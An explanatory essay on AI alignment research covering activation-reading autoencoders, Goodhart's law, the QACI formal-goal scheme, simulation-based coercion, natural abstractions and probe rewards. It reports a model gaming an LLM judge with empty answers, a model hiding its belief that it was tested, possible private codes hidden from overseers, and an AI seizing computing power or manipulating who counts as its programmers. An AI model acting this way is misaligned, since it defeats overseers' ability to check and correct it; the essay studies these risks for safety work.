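*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt at translation so far. The method trains two copies of a language model. One learns to describe a piece of the original model's activity in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. On three of Anthropic's Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. In checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this, and they confirmed the findings with other methods.

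This training uses no human labels, so it doesn't directly reward descriptions for matching what a person would believe. It also doesn't directly reward them for being true or readable. In principle, the two copies could learn a private code that gives ordinary words unusual meanings, without making the reconstruction any worse. The independent checks matter because, as the researchers acknowledge, nothing in the training explicitly encourages faithful descriptions.

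Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from explaining networks completely to safety research that could be useful within about 18 months. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people reading their output may miss more. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's team had also moved away from seeking complete explanations a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

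## Specifying something humans value to a superintelligent system

A monitor that reads a concept from a network's activity is useful if it is usually right. A recogniser that defines an agent's goal has to meet a higher standard, because the agent will search for anything the recogniser accepts, including things the designers never thought to test.

### When a recogniser becomes a goal

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two recognisers sort a million ordinary objects into strawberries and everything else. Recogniser A makes 50,000 mistakes, all of them misshapen strawberries that it rejects. Recogniser B makes only one, which is to accept a scrap of paper with an unusual pattern of red and yellow specks. Each then becomes the goal of an agent with £1,000 to spend on producing as many accepted objects as it can:

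| | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on a million ordinary objects | 50,000 | 1 |
| Cheapest thing it accepts | Well-shaped strawberry, 20p | Speckled scrap of paper, 0.1p |
| What the agent makes with £1,000 | 5,000 strawberries | 1,000,000 scraps of paper |

B does far better than A in the test but is useless as a goal. A's mistakes hardly matter, because the agent can grow well-shaped strawberries. With a powerful optimiser, the outcome depends on which passing object is easiest to produce, and we learn little about that from testing ordinary objects.

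Economists know a version of this problem as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The usual illustration is a Soviet factory that makes useless thumbtacks when planners count its nails, and useless lumps of metal when they weigh them. John Wentworth argues in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) that small inaccuracies don't cause such failures. Let U be the true value of an outcome and V its score, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If x has the highest score and y has the highest true value, then

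U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε.

An agent that maximises the score therefore loses at most 2ε. The guarantee fails if the score is badly wrong about even one outcome the agent can bring about.

The more outcomes the agent considers, the more likely it is to find such an outcome. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true values of plans are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Scores are nearly always within one point of the truth, but one plan in a million is overrated by thousands of points. The size of this error varies widely and is unrelated to the plan's true value. An agent that picks the best-scoring of 100 plans will almost certainly get a good one, worth about 99. An agent that searches ten million plans will do worse, because it will find about ten overrated plans and choose one of them, worth about 50 on average.

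*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives a general result of this kind, showing that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, a higher score goes with a lower value among the top-scoring options. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as extreme errors become more common, further optimisation gradually becomes useless and then harmful. Earlier work had assumed that errors are independent of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and find that the type of outcome stays the same when extreme errors and extreme true values are both rare. They also give an example in which extreme errors are common and too much optimisation does harm.

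Language models have already exploited recognisers in this way. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model by rewarding it whenever a second model judged that its answer matched a reference solution. The training collapsed, and the model produced answers of fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) that consisted of opening phrases without any reasoning, which the judge marked as correct. The researchers then trained new judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 empty openings labelled as wrong. These judges almost never accepted ten other empty answers kept for testing. This is an improvement, but a model trained against the new judges might find a weakness that nobody has tested.

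Some definitions do work even against an intelligent adversary. Wentworth's example is a device that must not leak its internal signals by radio. Requiring zero correlation between the leak and the signal is not enough. Suppose the signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leak is its square. The correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper learns about 0.92 bits from each leak. If the mutual information is zero, no eavesdropper can learn anything from the leak, however clever they are. Nobody has an equally dependable definition of "strawberry" or "person".

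### A goal anchored to a file

One response is to avoid defining such things and to base the goal on something with an exact definition instead. The most explicit formal attempt is QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), a scheme that Leake and Persson published in 2023 at Orthogonal, a non-profit research organisation in Europe.

Suppose a researcher has a computer generate several gigabytes of random digits and then looks at the file. If it contained a question, they would spend about a week writing an answer and then save it. The file is only noise, so the researcher never answers anything. But there may still be a fact about what they would have written if the file had contained a particular question, and QACI is a formula meant to refer to this fact.

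The formula covers every universe that a quantum computer could simulate and gives more weight to those with simpler starting states. In each universe, it looks for the file using a pair of programs. One takes the complete state of the universe at some moment and extracts the file, keeping everything else separately. The other puts a file back together with everything else to make a complete state. Here is a toy version, in which the universe is a grid of sixteen cells and the file is 1011:

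```
original state     after putting back 0110
1 0 1 1            0 1 1 0
0 0 1 0            0 0 1 0
1 1 0 0            1 1 0 0
0 1 0 1            0 1 0 1
```

The first program reads the top row, and the second overwrites it. The pair must work for every file of the same length, so the first program has to find 0110 in the altered grid. A program that always prints 1011 will fail.

A random file of several gigabytes is too long to turn up by chance, unlike a four-bit file. A pair of programs could still "find" it in any large block of memory by storing a list of bits to flip, but the formula gives more weight to short programs and almost none to one as long as the file. It also reduces the weight of slow programs, and of pairs whose altered universe shares little of its past with the original.

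If a pair of programs works at several moments, the formula uses the moment closest to the search's starting point. For example, it takes the first match after the question as the researcher's answer. This is meant to exclude copies that someone else makes later. Two more large files, which might contain the AI's code and a copy of Wikipedia, help to identify the right world and period. The researcher makes one before the random file and the other after it, but before anyone turns on the AI.

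The formula then replaces the random file with a request such as "return a good scoring of actions" and follows the altered universe forward until it finds the answer. The answer includes a long signature that the AI can't compute, which makes it hard to mistake for anything else. The formula interprets the answer as mathematics that gives each possible action a score.

The researcher doesn't have to solve the problem in one week. Their answer can include another use of the formula, with notes for a second imaginary week, and so on. Many such weeks can serve as checks on one another, in case the researcher has an accident in one of them.

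The AI chooses the action with the highest average score across all the universes and locations. It can't calculate this average exactly, so it must estimate it. In a dialogue that introduces the scheme, Leake compares this to guessing what a friend is thinking about. In principle the answer depends on the whole history of the universe, but people can make a reasonable guess without simulating that history.

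Leake chose data as the anchor because it allows "information-theoretic guarantees". A file is a list of bits, and a copy either matches it or doesn't. The bits are the same whether the computer turns out to consist of atoms or quantum fields, although the program that extracts them would have to change. A person has no such definition. An earlier scheme, PreDCA, has the AI look for the agent that created it, and needs extra tests to avoid choosing a fly or evolution. In QACI, the researcher is part of "everything else", so the formula never has to identify them, though the simulated physics has to preserve them intact. Their week comes before the AI's launch, so the AI can't manipulate them into giving it an easier goal.

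### When the search finds the wrong file

Leake describes two ways the formula could locate the wrong data. In a naive mislocation, a pair of programs happens to match something irrelevant, and inserting a question there produces garbage. In an adversarial mislocation, another agent has arranged for the formula to find data which that agent chose.

Leake hopes that naive mislocations will cancel out in the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that correct locations have 60 percent of the weight and give action X a score of 0.9 and action Y a score of 0.6. The other 40 percent is spread over unrelated locations whose scores average 0.5 for both actions. The totals are

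X: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74
Y: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56,

so the AI correctly chooses X. If an adversary controls the same 40 percent and scores X at 0 and Y at 1, the totals become 0.54 and 0.76, and the AI chooses Y.

The adversary could be an alien superintelligence or an AI on Earth that fills its surroundings with fake answers. Taking the closest match in time excludes fakes that appear later, and the signature makes fakes harder to produce. Leake also considers replacing the average with a bargaining rule that gives less influence to threats. None of these measures helps if someone launches a dangerous AI during one of the imaginary weeks, which Leake lists as an unsolved problem.

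Paul Christiano had raised a related worry about any AI whose goal refers to the causes of its observations. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, explains how the attack would work. Suppose a distant superintelligence runs many simulations of an AI, say, 999, and none of the simulated copies can tell that it isn't the original. If the AI knows this and considers itself equally likely to be any of the thousand, it will conclude that it is probably in a simulation. If its goal is to do what its programmers want, its most likely "programmers" are then whatever the superintelligence put at the other end of the simulated keyboard.

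The superintelligence never has to contact the AI, because the harm comes from the AI's own reasoning about what a superintelligence would do. The attack therefore works only if the AI reasons about what causes its observations and its beliefs about its surroundings can redirect its goal. The AI must also expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens here, and to choose as if their decisions could influence its predictions of them. That last condition is speculative, because nobody knows how such minds would make decisions.

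QACI is unusually exposed to this attack because its formula has the AI consider every computable universe, including those with simulators. A simulator that ran a copy of our world could read the random file there, so the file's length would not protect it. Leake also asks whether quantum physics might let aliens produce every possible file in some branch of the universe.

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens at all. A capable AI would naturally reach that subject, for instance when it wondered why nobody has detected alien life, so the designers would have to suppress it. Yudkowsky also suggests giving people a check that acts directly on the AI's inputs, such as a switch, because nobody far away can press it. An AI limited to practical tasks might work well under both restrictions, but an AI that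 has to estimate the value of QACI's formula would find it much harder to avoid thinking about other universes.

### Asking the programmers

One plan is for the AI to ask its programmers whenever its goal becomes unclear. To do this, it must be able to recognise them, and a recogniser based on carbon atoms would fail just when the AI most needed their help. If the AI then asks someone else what a programmer is, it needs a way to recognise that person too.

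The designers could stop this regress by defining the programmers as whoever types at a particular keyboard, but the AI could then satisfy the definition by typing on the keyboard itself or finding someone more agreeable to do it. Defining them as the people who caused its code to exist would exclude these impostors, but Christiano's simulators could exploit that definition. QACI avoids the regress by identifying a file instead of a person, but it risks mislocating the file.

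The regress may matter less for an AI that isn't looking for a way around its instructions. It needs to recognise only the few people it already deals with every day, and a rough recogniser could be enough. But an AI whose goal would be easier to achieve if people gave different answers has a reason to look for other people to ask.

### Borderline cases

Even when the AI asks the right people, the facts may not settle the question. Nearly all carbon atoms have six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons but forms the same chemical bonds. Yudkowsky's diamond-making agent would have to decide whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond. It could use physics to work out everything about how the crystal behaves, including that half of its atoms will turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Someone who wants a hard cutting edge might accept the crystal, while someone who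 wants a stone to last forever would not. The agent has to know what the diamond is for, and the goal of making diamond doesn't specify that.

Yudkowsky compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Chimpanzees have brains built much like human brains, but with a smaller frontal cortex. Suppose everyone agrees that they can plan and feel empathy but can't use language with the nested structure of human sentences. People could still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter. Anyone who redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would have to choose which ones were necessary, and that choice would settle whether chimpanzees count. Even if such moral questions have correct answers, as some philosophers think, a description of the chimpanzee's particles doesn't contain them.

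Optimisation makes these decisions more important, because a borderline case that hardly affects how people use a word could determine almost everything an AI does. In everyday life, a definition of "person" that includes chimpanzees changes how we classify a small number of animals. An AI that used this definition and aimed to create as many happy people as possible might find that chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of human ones, need fewer resources, and it could then fill the world with them.

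### Formal, shared or learned concepts

Researchers disagree about how to give an AI a goal that keeps its meaning as the AI changes. Leake wants the goal defined entirely in mathematics. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* argues that human concepts break as an AI learns and redesigns itself, so a goal that refers to concepts in its current model may not carry over to the next version. A mathematical expression has the same value however the AI represents the world. A more capable AI would only estimate that value more accurately, so its behaviour should improve.

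A commenter on the essay objected that their own moral judgements depend on fuzzy recognition that no simple formula could capture. QACI addresses this because its formula only has to locate a file, and the researcher makes the judgements. Another commenter asked to see the method applied first to an easier problem, such as making diamonds. Orthogonal replied that diamond is harder to define than a file, and that QACI would produce diamonds if the people answering its questions wanted them. This reply is consistent, but it leaves QACI without an obvious small test.

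A reader of Leake's dialogue worried that the scheme might work only if the AI were strongly superintelligent, when it would be safer to increase an AI's abilities gradually. Orthogonal replied to a similar comment that QACI now scores actions, so a weaker system could produce something modest, such as written advice. A more serious difficulty is that the AI optimizes only for its formula. Leake accepts that it would take over the world for computing power if it could, so its operators have to confine it until it outputs its single action, and confining a superintelligence may be as hard as giving it a good goal.

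Orthogonal said in its founding statement, *Orthogonal*, that it expected significant progress within "months to years". The 2023 formalisation leaves some functions undefined, including the one that produces signatures. As of April 2026, Leake's LessWrong account, carado, listed only a few posts after that formalisation. The newest describes malignancy in the prior as a strong crux for designing goals. This malignancy is hostile influence through the universes that the AI considers, and adversarial mislocation is an example of it.

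Wentworth hopes to find concepts that humans and AIs are bound to share. He plans to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, choose a good target among them and direct the AI's planning at it, which he calls retargeting the search. The best argument for expecting shared concepts is that the world limits which concepts work. Wentworth once expected evolved systems to be hopelessly tangled, but changed his mind after reading about the simple, recurring circuits that biologists had found in cells. In his view, researchers who find a neural network incomprehensible have usually imposed their own divisions on it, for example by assuming that each neuron represents one concept.

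The plan depends on human values being among the shared concepts, but commenters doubt that ideas such as love and humour are shared. It also depends on the AI having a goal that someone can replace. One critic of John Wentworth's 2025 update to the plan argues that values are spread throughout the mind. In the critic's thought experiment, scientists with centuries of research might be able to edit a person's brain to make them work on a chosen maths problem for ten minutes. Making that problem the purpose of the person's life would be far harder, because their old habits and principles would reassert themselves.

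In the discussion of *The Plan 2025 Update* (2025), another commenter replied that people can plan for goals they don't have nearly as well as for their own. This suggests that the ability to plan is largely separate from any particular goal. After a few hours' thought, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, but human values still seemed harder because the edit would have to keep working however the AI developed.

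Natural latents give part of the theory Wentworth needs, but at the end of 2025 he described the search for the next step as "wide open". Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that one to ten people work on the subject full time.

The remaining option is to use concepts that trained models already have, without first explaining why the models have them. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this with factual accuracy. They trained probes on a language model's internal activity to detect claims that were probably false and to assess attempts to fix them. The labels came from a larger model that could search the web. During training, the language model kept, retracted or corrected each flagged claim, and the probes' output formed part of its reward. The probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the model,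 so the model couldn't raise its reward by changing how it represented its claims.

With the probes still checking its work and choosing the best of 32 attempted fixes, the trained model was 58 percent less likely to make false claims than the original. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Inserting the fixes as the model wrote improved what followed, which accounted for another 35 points, and the fixes themselves accounted for 13. Scoring a fix with probes cost about a ninetieth as much as using the larger model. Prasad and colleagues argue that a simple probe on an existing concept leaves less room for unintended solutions than a large model trained to predict human ratings.

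Some evidence also suggests that further training leaves learned concepts in place. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) represents each of three concepts as a direction in a model's internal activity, and compares the directions before and after reinforcement learning on programming problems, both with and without an opportunity to cheat. The similarity was at least 0.99 in every case, where 1 means that the direction hasn't changed.

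This is a milder test than Leake's scenario, in which an AI rebuilds its picture of the physical world. Accuracy is also an easier target than human welfare, because a web search is often enough to check a claim. The judge that accepted empty answers had also learned a concept of correctness, and it failed once another model optimised against it. Learned concepts have already improved how a working model behaves, which neither QACI nor retargeting has done, but no one has tested them against an optimiser much more capable than the people checking the results.
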